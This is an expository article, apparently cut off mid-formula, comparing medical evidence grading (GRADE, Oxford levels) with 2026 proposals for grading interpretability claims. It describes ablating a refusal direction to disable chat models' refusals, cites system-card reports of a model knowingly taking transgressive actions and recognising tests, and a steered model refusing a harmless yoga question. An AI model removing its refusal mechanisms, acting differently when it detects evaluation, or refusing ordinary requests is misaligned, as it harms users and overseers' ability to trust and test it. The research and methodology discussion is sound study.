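# Graded evidence hierarchies for interpretability claims, and their model in evidence-based medicine

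## Why grade the evidence for a claim about a model's internals?

A graded evidence hierarchy sorts claims by the strength of their evidence, usually into a few named levels. Medicine has long used such hierarchies. In 2026 several groups proposed similar ones for interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations, and researchers treat a list of them as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of activity that each input produces to a greater or lesser degree. An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a trained network represents, computes or causes. Developers choose the training procedure but do not design the parts it produces, so researchers need experiments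 to find out what a part does.

How much a researcher may claim about a direction in a model, such as that it controls refusal, depends on which tools the researcher has used. Chat models refuse some requests as harmful and answer most others. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to one direction in each of 13 openly available models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave a candidate direction at each of several word positions in every layer. They kept the candidate that worked best on a small validation set and then tested it on fresh requests.

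### The basic tools, applied to refusal

The easiest method is to look at examples. A researcher runs many texts through the model, ranks them by how strongly each activates the direction, and reads the top of the list. If the top fifty are all requests for help with crimes, the direction may be related to refusal, but it may equally be related to crime or the imperative mood. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many laboratories, describes more serious problems. Readers find plausible themes even in arbitrarily chosen directions. In one experiment on the language model BERT, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

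A probe measures what a reader would otherwise judge by eye. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, here "refused" or "answered", from the activations alone. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In ordinary data, the harmful requests are also mostly the refused ones, so a probe for refusal may actually be detecting harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second just after it. Some disguised requests suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

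Both tools need somebody to suggest a direction or a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent the activations using a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Finding a feature that activates on refusals and little else would be encouraging, but not finding one would mean little, because the set of features depends on the SAE's training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

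The evidence so far comes from observation, but in ablation the researcher intervenes by removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Arditi and colleagues took each activation x and subtracted its part along the refusal direction r̂, leaving x − r̂(r̂·x), at every layer and position. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and the ablation largely disabled refusal. This is evidence of necessity, meaning that the behaviour fails without the component. Careful researchers also ablate random components of the same size, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because a network may break for reasons unrelated to the component under study.

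In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations and watches the output. When researchers added the refusal direction, models refused harmless requests too. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Activation patching, which sits between ablation and steering, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In a textbook case, the two prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy, and the researcher looks for the component whose copied activation changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". For refusal, the researcher would measure the activation's value along the refusal direction during a harmful request, then copy that value into the run for a similarly worded harmless request. The copied value is one the model computed itself, which may not be true of a vector added in steering. But Lan, Oozeer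 and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of prompts, and even the choice between two ways of scoring the output, can change which components look important.

With ablation and steering in hand, Arditi and colleagues called the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. The second word needs care. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency by a different experiment, in which the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the component with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour is left:

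sufficiency = (average performance with only the component active) ÷ (average performance of the intact model).

Adding a direction to an otherwise intact model is an easier test to pass. It shows that the direction can trigger refusal when the rest of the model is there to carry it out. Two papers may therefore both report "sufficiency" after running different tests. Barez and colleagues also ask for specificity, the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the target behaviour rather than on a set of control behaviours.

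Later work has also weakened the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ geometrically, but steering along any of them has much the same effect, and ablation leaves other refusal components in place. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. The weaker claim that the original direction can switch refusal on and off has held up well, but the stronger claim that refusal runs through this direction alone has not. The original interventions could not have distinguished between the two claims.

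### Two accounts of one small network

Advocates of stricter standards like to cite a much simpler network, for which researchers could check every possible input. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and has to name the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a mathematical group because combining any two always gives one of the 120. The network has a single hidden layer and learns the task perfectly.

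Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that such networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. One can assign each permutation g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the permutations. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer.

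They gave four lines of evidence. First, the output scores followed the predicted traces, and two such patterns explained 84.8% of the scores' variance. Second, the input and output weights occupied only the 17 dimensions that the matrices need, out of a possible 120. Third, the hidden layer contained the entries of the product matrix. Fourth, they ran ablations. When they removed the product of the main matrix representation from the hidden layer, the loss (the measure of error in training) rose from about two millionths to 7.55. When they replaced the neurons that carried the matrix entries with the exact entries, the loss fell by 70%.

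A year later, the same conference, ICML, published a rival account. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that sort permutations into blocks called cosets. For example, all the permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form one coset. Each neuron helps determine whether the answer lies in a particular coset, and enough of these results together identify a single permutation. More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed this pattern to some degree.

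They too intervened on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden layer should ruin the computation, while reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They also replaced the network's nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, with one that makes them positive. The loss fell further, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They concluded that most of the evidence for matrices fitted cosets just as well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

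Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in the individual neurons of every network they examined. Neither earlier account explained how the neurons work together. They explained this with a finite set of vectors that the matrices permute, and both patterns follow from this structure.

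They also tested explanations in a way that was new for this task. They turned each explanation into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, faster than by trying all the inputs. If the explanation describes the network well, the proven minimum should be close to the true accuracy. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never yielded a minimum above zero. Their own explanation yielded one near 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for the other half, and inspection showed that many networks in the second half didn't fit the explanation. They acknowledge that they understand only about half of the networks they trained, and that a minimum of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, since something may have been lost in translating it from an informal description into a proof.

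Near the end of their paper, Wu and colleagues report the finding that matters most for grading. They repeated the coset interventions on a network that, by their analysis, the coset account cannot fit, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, the fact that they didn't was much weaker support than it looked.

Lan and colleagues open their call for auditing standards with this dispute. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible, and an outsider who needed to rely on one had no way to choose between them. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines that an auditor could apply, and they cite GRADE, the main system for rating certainty in medical evidence, as one precedent. Complaints about standards of evidence are common in the field. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as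 conclusions, and Barez and colleagues write that results often come from hand-picked examples without proper baselines.

### How a laboratory words its evidence

How a toy network combines permutations doesn't affect anyone's safety, but AI companies now cite internal evidence in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. By June 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was more definite about the model's reckless actions: "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

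The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a numerical scale to grade evidence about the model's internal states. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and three days later the LessWrong user cheema (2026) quoted and criticised the scale in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated test, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a given internal state, such as recognising that the situation is a test. A score of 1 means the state is absent. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but "not connected to anything the model does". At 6 or more, "the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action". On awareness of being tested, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared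 with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

This is already a rough grading scheme. Its middle band gives the same score to poor evidence for a state and to good evidence for a state that has no effect. Its upper band depends on the word "connect", but the quoted definition does not require anyone to have ablated or steered the state to see whether the choice changes. cheema similarly objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested alters the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers may be right to take 43% as the share of transcripts in which this awareness had an effect, but the scale alone does not establish that.

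An earlier card had a different kind of gap. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) points out that Anthropic used two main sets of internal tools to study misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview but did not report results from both for the most important episodes. The evidence could therefore still be explained either by emotion-like states or by the situation the model was in. This is the same problem as in the group-operations case, but in a model that people use.

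### The order researchers already assume

Most researchers roughly rank types of evidence, even if they do not write the ranking down. Inspecting examples ranks lowest, followed by correlation, intervention and, at the top, prediction. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm, and they judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues also rank causal tests above observation alone. For refusal, the strongest evidence would be correctly predicting which unfamiliar requests a model will refuse, using its activations and an account of how the refusal direction works.

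The 2026 proposals would make such an order official, with named tiers and conditions for reaching each. The group-operations case gives a reason to doubt that this would help. Both of the conflicting papers had reached the intervention step, and the coset paper also reported some successful predictions, so a scheme that graded only the methods used would have rated both accounts highly. If graders also had to judge whether the same results would have appeared had the account been false, they might have caught the problem two papers earlier. Whether making the order official helps therefore depends on what the tiers require, whether independent graders would agree, and whether researchers would respond by running better experiments or only by filling in the forms better.

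## How does medicine rank and grade evidence?

At first, medical graders looked almost only at method. A level of evidence is a rank based on a study's design, so a randomised trial outranks a series of case reports regardless of what either found. Users of GRADE, now the usual system for medical guidelines, instead rate all the evidence on one outcome of one treatment. They also have to judge how far the results might mislead, which nobody had to do in the group-operations dispute.

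### Ranking studies by their design

Study designs differ mainly in how well they rule out other explanations. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups should be alike in everything else. A cohort study follows people who happened to receive a treatment and people who did not, and compares their outcomes. A case-control study starts with people who had the outcome and people who did not, and looks back at what treatment they received. In both of these designs, the treated patients may have been healthier or richer to begin with, a problem known as confounding. A case series describes only treated patients, with no comparison group.

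The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination produced the first formal ranking in 1979, when it had to advise on what routine check-ups should cover. Level I required at least one randomised trial. Within Level II, well-designed cohort and case-control studies, preferably from more than one centre, ranked above comparisons between times or places with and without the treatment. Level III was the opinion of respected authorities. The task force also gave each recommendation a letter, from A (good evidence for including a condition in the check-up) through C (poor evidence) to E (good evidence for leaving it out). These letters still depended heavily on the quality of the evidence, which was the only difference between an A and a B.

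When the US Preventive Services Task Force adopted the scheme in 1988, it added a category for controlled trials without randomisation and let dramatic results from uncontrolled trials count as level II. Other organisations wrote their own versions, and by one count medicine now has more than 80 hierarchies.

One of the best known comes from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). According to CEBM (2016), the centre produced its first levels in 1998 for *Evidence-Based On Call*, a guide for hospital doctors, to make the search for evidence feasible and its results explicit. By the time of CEBM's *Levels of Evidence* (2009) there were ten ranks, from 1a to 5, with separate columns for questions such as diagnosis and prognosis. Rank 1c, "all or none", covered treatments so effective that some patients now survived a condition that had previously killed everyone. With *The Oxford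 2011 Levels of Evidence* (2011), CEBM cut the ranks to five. For the question of whether a treatment helps, they are:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or n-of-1 trials |
| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Non-randomised controlled cohort or follow-up study |
| 4 | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients |
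| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question using a stated method. In an n-of-1 trial, a single patient receives a treatment and an alternative in random order. Mechanism-based reasoning, which ranks lowest, is inference from how the body or the drug works.

CEBM meant the table as a guide to which evidence to look at first, not as a verdict on individual studies. In its introduction to the table, CEBM (2017) asks the reader to imagine having a few minutes, or at most a few hours, to decide on a treatment, with five boxes of evidence to choose from. The levels give the order in which to open the boxes. Ranking by study design suits this purpose because anyone can recognise a randomised trial quickly. But the design alone doesn't show whether the investigators ran the trial well, whether other trials agree with it, or whether its patients resemble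 the patient being treated. A footnote to the 2011 table allows users to move a study down for such reasons, or up for a very large effect, but sets no thresholds for doing so.

### What GRADE rates

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people dissatisfied with the existing grading systems. It published its own system in 2004, partly to end the confusion caused by having so many. According to the group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. The most compact statement of the procedure is Core GRADE, a simplified version that Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, and colleagues published as a series in *The BMJ* in 2025.

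Reviewers start with a question that has four parts, known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The question must be specific enough to rate the evidence against, such as "In adults with heart failure, does this drug, compared with placebo, reduce hospital admissions within a year?" Reviewers then collect the relevant studies and usually pool their results in a meta-analysis, which yields one estimate of the effect. They rate the evidence for each important outcome separately, because the same trials may give strong evidence about admissions, which are common, and weak evidence about a rare side effect.

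The raters must also decide what they want to be certain of. GRADE defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues) dates this definition to 2017. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds, the null (no effect) and the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients would regard as important). To use the minimal important difference, raters need absolute numbers, because a treatment that halves a risk may lower it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and patients may care about the first reduction but not the second.

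Study design sets the starting level of certainty. Randomised trials start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because statistical adjustment can never remove all the confounding. Non-randomised studies assessed with ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist, are an exception. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that ROBINS-I already counts leftover confounding as a source of bias, so starting at low would penalise the studies twice for it. The final grade should be the same either way.

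The starting level also does not apply when a comparison group would add nothing. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85. Almost nobody suffers these injuries in a given month without the procedure. Guyatt and colleagues therefore consider the figures as reliable as those from a rigorous randomised trial, although the study had no control group.

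### Five reasons to rate down

From the starting level, raters consider five possible problems, and each can cost one level or sometimes two.

Risk of bias concerns flaws in how investigators ran the studies. Bias is a systematic departure from the true effect, so unlike random error it does not shrink as studies get larger. In a trial, it can arise if staff know which treatment the next patient will get, if patients or assessors know who received what, or if many patients drop out. Core GRADE users label each study as low or high risk. The number of failings that makes a study "high risk" is partly up to the reviewers. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews, which required one, two and three failings respectively. They consider a threshold above two hard to defend, but concede that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

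If high-risk studies carry more than 55% or 65% of the weight in the pooled estimate (reviewers choose the threshold), raters usually lower the evidence's rating by one level. If there is enough low-risk evidence, they compare its results with those of the high-risk studies. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that treatment shortened hospital stays by one day, while the high-risk trials found a reduction of more than four days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating.

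Raters also ask which way a bias would push the result. Several unblinded trials tested whether adding primaquine to a malaria treatment causes more side effects. Doctors who know a patient is taking an extra drug are quicker to blame it for symptoms, so the lack of blinding should have made primaquine look worse. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the flaw strengthened the conclusion that the drug was safe, and the reviewers did not lower their rating of the evidence. A grader of the coset experiments would have needed the same kind of reasoning.

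Inconsistency means unexplained differences between studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two invented sets of four studies. In one, the risk ratios (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) all lie between 0.71 and 0.76. In the other, two studies find that treatment cuts the risk by more than half, while two find that it raises the risk by 17% and 25%. Only the second set justifies lowering the rating of the evidence. Even large differences don't matter if nearly all the estimates fall on the same side of the chosen threshold, since the conclusion would be the same.

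Reviewers may find an explanation for the differences, such as a drug working better in older people. Under Core GRADE, they should write down no more than about three hypotheses beforehand and predict the direction of each, to guard against inventing explanations afterwards. One team expected early HIV treatment to do worse in tuberculosis patients with very low counts of an immune cell. The results leaned the other way, which the team could have counted as support if it had predicted only "a difference".

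Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. Most differences in age or sex do not count, because relative effects seldom vary much between such groups. A more serious case is a surrogate outcome, such as a laboratory value that stands in for something patients can feel. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of good evidence that became indirect over time. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant spread, and the antibodies neutralised it poorly in laboratory tests. Because the trials had studied patients infected with earlier variants, a World Health Organization panel treated them as very indirect evidence for patients with omicron.

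Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, usually measured by the 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies. Raters lower the evidence by one level if this interval crosses their chosen threshold. In another analysis of steroids for pneumonia, Guyatt and colleagues report 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so a reviewer who asks only whether steroids save lives does not rate down. A reviewer who regards 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference must rate down, because the interval includes smaller reductions. A reviewer who sets the threshold at 5 need not.

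Raters usually lower the evidence by two levels when the interval includes both important benefit and important harm. Large effects from small trials often vanish in later ones, so if a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%, raters also compare the total number of patients with the number that a single well-planned trial would need. If there are too few patients, they rate the evidence down even though the interval crosses no threshold.

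Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 positive. Companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that almost every trial had succeeded. Raters seldom have such records, so they look for indirect signs, such as a set of small trials all funded by industry, or a gap in a chart of results where small negative studies should be. Small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias, and Core GRADE offers only the labels "undetected" and "strongly suspected".

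### Reasons to rate up

Evidence from non-randomised studies starts with a low rating, but raters can raise it if they have found no serious fault in the studies. The main reason for raising it is a large effect. Raters can add one level for a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5, and two for a ratio above 5 or below 0.2, because few confounders are strong enough to produce such ratios alone. Observational studies of infant sleep found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues would raise that evidence by one level.

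Raters may also raise their rating of the evidence if larger doses produce larger effects, but a confounder can create the same pattern. Several case-control studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more often they had pancreatic cancer. Smoking explained the association, because smokers drank more coffee and heavy smokers drank the most. The full GRADE system has one more reason for raising a rating, which applies when the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

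### What the four grades mean

The result is one of four grades. *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides from Cochrane, the main international publisher of systematic reviews, explains each grade by how far the true effect may be from the estimate. Guyatt and colleagues add standard wording so that readers unfamiliar with GRADE can tell the grades apart.

| Grade | What it says about the true effect | Wording for a benefit |
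|---|---|---|
| High | Very probably close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly quite different | It likely has an important benefit |
| Low | May be quite different | It may have an important benefit |
| Very low | Probably quite different | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

The explanation in the middle column is older than the definition by thresholds, and the two can lead to different grades. An estimate of 29 fewer deaths may be far from the true number, yet the evidence may leave little doubt that the treatment saves some lives. Under the newer definition, reviewers can give that evidence a high grade for the claim that a benefit exists.

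### A worked rating

Suppose that six randomised trials, with about 4,200 patients in total, have tested an invented drug for heart failure. The outcome is admission to hospital within a year. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.97. Without the drug, 100 in every 1,000 patients enter hospital, so the number of admissions avoided per 1,000 is:

100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20, with an interval from 100 × (1 − 0.97) = 3 to 100 × (1 − 0.66) = 34.

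The reviewers judge that patients would consider 10 fewer admissions per 1,000 the smallest important benefit. The estimated benefit is 20 fewer per 1,000, which exceeds this threshold, so they rate how certain they are that the drug has an important benefit. They start the rating at high because the evidence comes from randomised trials.

They check imprecision next. The interval runs from 3 to 34, which crosses 10, so the true benefit may be too small to matter. The interval includes no harm, so they lower the rating by only one level, to moderate.

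Next the reviewers look at how the investigators ran the trials. In four of the six, which carry 70% of the weight, the doctors who decided on admissions knew which patients were taking the drug. These doctors may have been more willing to admit patients on placebo, which would exaggerate the drug's benefit. The two better trials carry too little weight to rely on alone, so the reviewers lower the rating another level, to low.

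The other three checks raise no concern. The six risk ratios lie between 0.74 and 0.86, and their intervals overlap widely. The patients and the outcome match the question. Public funders registered all the trials in advance and reported every result. The final grade is low, and the summary reads, "The drug may have an important benefit."

The same data would get a different grade for a different claim. If the reviewers asked only whether the drug prevents any admissions, the threshold would be a risk ratio of 1. The upper end of the interval is 0.97, so they would not downgrade the evidence for imprecision and would grade it moderate. They would also give a moderate grade to the claim of an important benefit if the patients were sicker and 400 in 1,000 would be admitted without the drug. The same risk ratios would then mean 80 fewer admissions per 1,000, with an interval from 12 to 136,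 which is entirely above the threshold of 10.

A GRADE rating applies to a claim, not to a set of experiments. The refusal interventions, for example, gave much stronger evidence that one direction can switch refusal on and off than that refusal depends on that direction alone. A single grade for the experiments would hide this difference.

### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE makes the recommendation a separate step, because certainty about a treatment's effects does not settle what doctors should do. A recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong recommendation for a treatment means in effect that patients should have it, and a conditional one means that they probably should. Recommendations against a treatment use the same two grades.

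When a guideline panel considers several outcomes critical to its decision, the overall certainty is usually the lowest grade among them, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. If a panel had high certainty that the invented drug causes dizziness but low certainty that it prevents admissions, its overall certainty would be low. The panel would then weigh the benefits against the harms and the burden of treatment, taking into account what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary considerations. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

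High certainty does not always lead to a strong recommendation, because a panel may know exactly what a drug does and still find that its benefits barely outweigh its harms. Occasionally a panel makes a strong recommendation on weak evidence. The panel on the covid-19 antibodies, for example, had no trials in patients with omicron, but Guyatt and colleagues report that it concluded from the laboratory results that the antibodies were very unlikely to work and that strong recommendations against them were warranted.

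### Why some of its authors simplified GRADE

By 2025, GRADE had become hard to follow. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Guyatt attributes this to two decades of papers that left users with badly organised and partly outdated guidance. Official advice was spread over several journals, and reviewers had to work out which articles still applied.

Core GRADE reduces the full system to seven papers with flow charts, and it covers only comparisons of one treatment with one alternative. It leaves out network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, partly through trials that never tested them against each other. Guyatt and colleagues also dropped the full system's thresholds for moderate and large effects, because the thresholds added little of importance and users had found them difficult. Core GRADE classes studies as either low or high risk of bias, and it rates evidence up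 only for large effects or dose-response.

The same preference shows in the choice of checklists. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, uses questions and algorithms to assess five sources of bias. Guyatt and colleagues praise its clear reasoning, but they cite studies in which users found it difficult and often disagreed with one another. They think a newer tool with six core items fits Core GRADE better, though they acknowledge that reviewers have little experience with it. RoB 2's detail did not ensure consistent ratings, and a long checklist for interpretability may have the same problem.

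Core GRADE is an independent proposal that the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed. In the same year, the group launched its own official source, *The GRADE Book*. Cochrane's *Spotlight On GRADEing* (2025) reports that the book makes major changes to the method, built around decision thresholds. The group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches", since a system meant to replace many others no longer serves its purpose if it splits into variants. Anyone who borrows from GRADE must now choose between two current versions.

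### Design as a starting point

In the Oxford table of 2009, a single randomised trial with a narrow confidence interval ranked 1b. In GRADE, evidence from such a trial starts at high but can end at very low, and a set of cohort studies with a very large effect can reach high. Study design still matters a lot, because most cohort studies stay in the lower half of the scale. But design alone no longer decides the grade, and anyone who disagrees with a rating can see which step to dispute. CEBM moved in the same direction in 2011, when it added its footnote listing several of GRADE's reasons for rating down. GRADE goes further by requiring raters to consider every reason explicitly.

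Raters use judgment, rather than a formula, to combine these steps into a rating. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of Guyatt's answers to users, includes a question about two large, well-run trials with a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, meaning no effect, so the reviewers must rate the evidence down at least once. Guyatt would rate it down twice, because the interval extends to a 13% increase in deaths, which is a substantial possibility of harm. But if the evidence had already lost a level for another reason, he might take off only one for imprecision, so that the final rating is low rather than very low. Elsewhere on the page, he calls it a fundamental principle that ratings reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", or overall impressions.

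On this view, a rater whose grade looks wrong should reconsider the steps. That protects against absurd results from a mechanical count. It also lets a rater settle on a grade first and then find deductions to match, and lets two careful raters with different overall impressions give the same evidence different grades.

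## What graded schemes have been proposed for interpretability?

Three proposals from 2026 would grade different things in interpretability research. Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, grades a claim about a part of a model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, which grades a method. Lan and colleagues sketch letter grades for one property of a circuit, a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out some behaviour. A GRADE rating, by contrast, covers the whole body of evidence on one outcome.

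In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* ranked three ways to test an explanation. The most demanding uses real tasks and the people who normally do them, the next uses simplified tasks and ordinary volunteers, and the least demanding uses a formal measure and no people. In 2022, Tilman Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks and called for more tests of whether interpretability tools help engineers diagnose and debug networks. Neither paper offered a way to grade a particular finding about a particular model.

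### Five tiers for a claim

Mechanistic Validity covers claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its website lists no author, and its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026. No laboratory, journal or outside paper appears to have adopted it. But it is the most detailed of the three proposals, and it specifies the evidence a claim needs at each tier.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* sorts the 27 criteria a grader works through into five groups. Construct validity is whether the claim names a coherent thing, and measurement validity is whether the instruments are trustworthy. Internal validity is whether the component does the job attributed to it, and external validity is whether the result holds beyond the conditions of the experiment. These four come from social science textbooks on experimental design. The framework adds interpretive validity, which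 is whether the explanation of the component stays within the evidence.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page sets the minimum evidence for each tier. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined component or feature, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size does; the effect is large; the claim states its level of description |
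| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component alone reproduces the behaviour to a stated tolerance; its removal mostly spares other behaviours; the result repeats across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds; the measurement is reliable and has a published reference point |
| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions agree; the mechanism appears on two new sets of prompts or in two sizes of model; different search procedures find overlapping circuits; of three or more testable predictions, at least two have come true under different methods |
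| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every component has a known function; a new numerical prediction came true after researchers stated it; tests show where the mechanism stops working; all five kinds of validity pass |

A feature from a sparse autoencoder can reach the first tier without any intervention. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1* page gives the example of a feature in the language model GPT-2 Small that seems to represent nouns. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the direction a noun probe found (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), and in 18 of the 20 texts that activate it most, the active word is a noun. But the feature might equally track how common a word is. To reach tier 2, researchers have to ablate or patch the feature and show that this harms the model's handling of nouns more than a random control does.

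Most published circuit findings are in tier 2, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* page. To reach tier 3, a claim needs both sufficiency and specificity, because either can mislead alone. A large enough part of a network will reproduce almost any behaviour, so a circuit may be sufficient only because it includes too much. A component may also be specific to one behaviour while other components contribute most of that behaviour.

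Tier 4 depends on methods that would fail for different reasons, so running activation patching twice with different settings counts only as replication. The framework's best example is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Researchers have identified induction heads by their attention patterns, their weights and when they form in training, as well as through searches across models and ablation. Graders also have to report how much the circuits found by different methods overlap, usually as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The framework sets no minimum overlap, so two graders could disagree about whether the same overlap counts as agreement between methods.

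The standard example of tier 5 is a one-layer network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour clock. They explained its weights as a set of waves that the network combines. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* page also credits the explanation for correctly predicting that the network's confidence would rise and fall periodically, and for having a known limit, since the mechanism fails on multiplication. "Within scope" means that the claim covers only this network on this task.

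Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, by contrast, puts prediction first. Researchers register a prediction and test it on models they have not yet examined, then intervene with controls, and finally check whether the result generalises. These are stages of a study, and Bugaud does not assign them grades.

### Moving up, down and sideways

Under Mechanistic Validity, a claim moves up a tier only when it meets every condition of the next one. If it meets four out of five, the grader records this but leaves the claim at its current tier. A failure in one kind of validity also limits how high the claim can rise, however strong the other evidence is.

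New evidence can lower a claim's tier. A claim drops out of tier 5 if someone finds a component the account doesn't explain, or if a numerical prediction fails. It drops out of tier 4 if the methods turn out to disagree about the core components, and out of tier 3 if the ablation turns out to damage unrelated tasks as much. A tier 2 claim returns to tier 1 if the effect disappears under a better form of ablation, or if ablating random components produces it too.

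Two verdicts sit outside the ladder. A claim is "underdetermined" when two or more accounts fit the evidence about equally well. The idea is easiest to see in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence | account 1) ÷ P(evidence | account 2).

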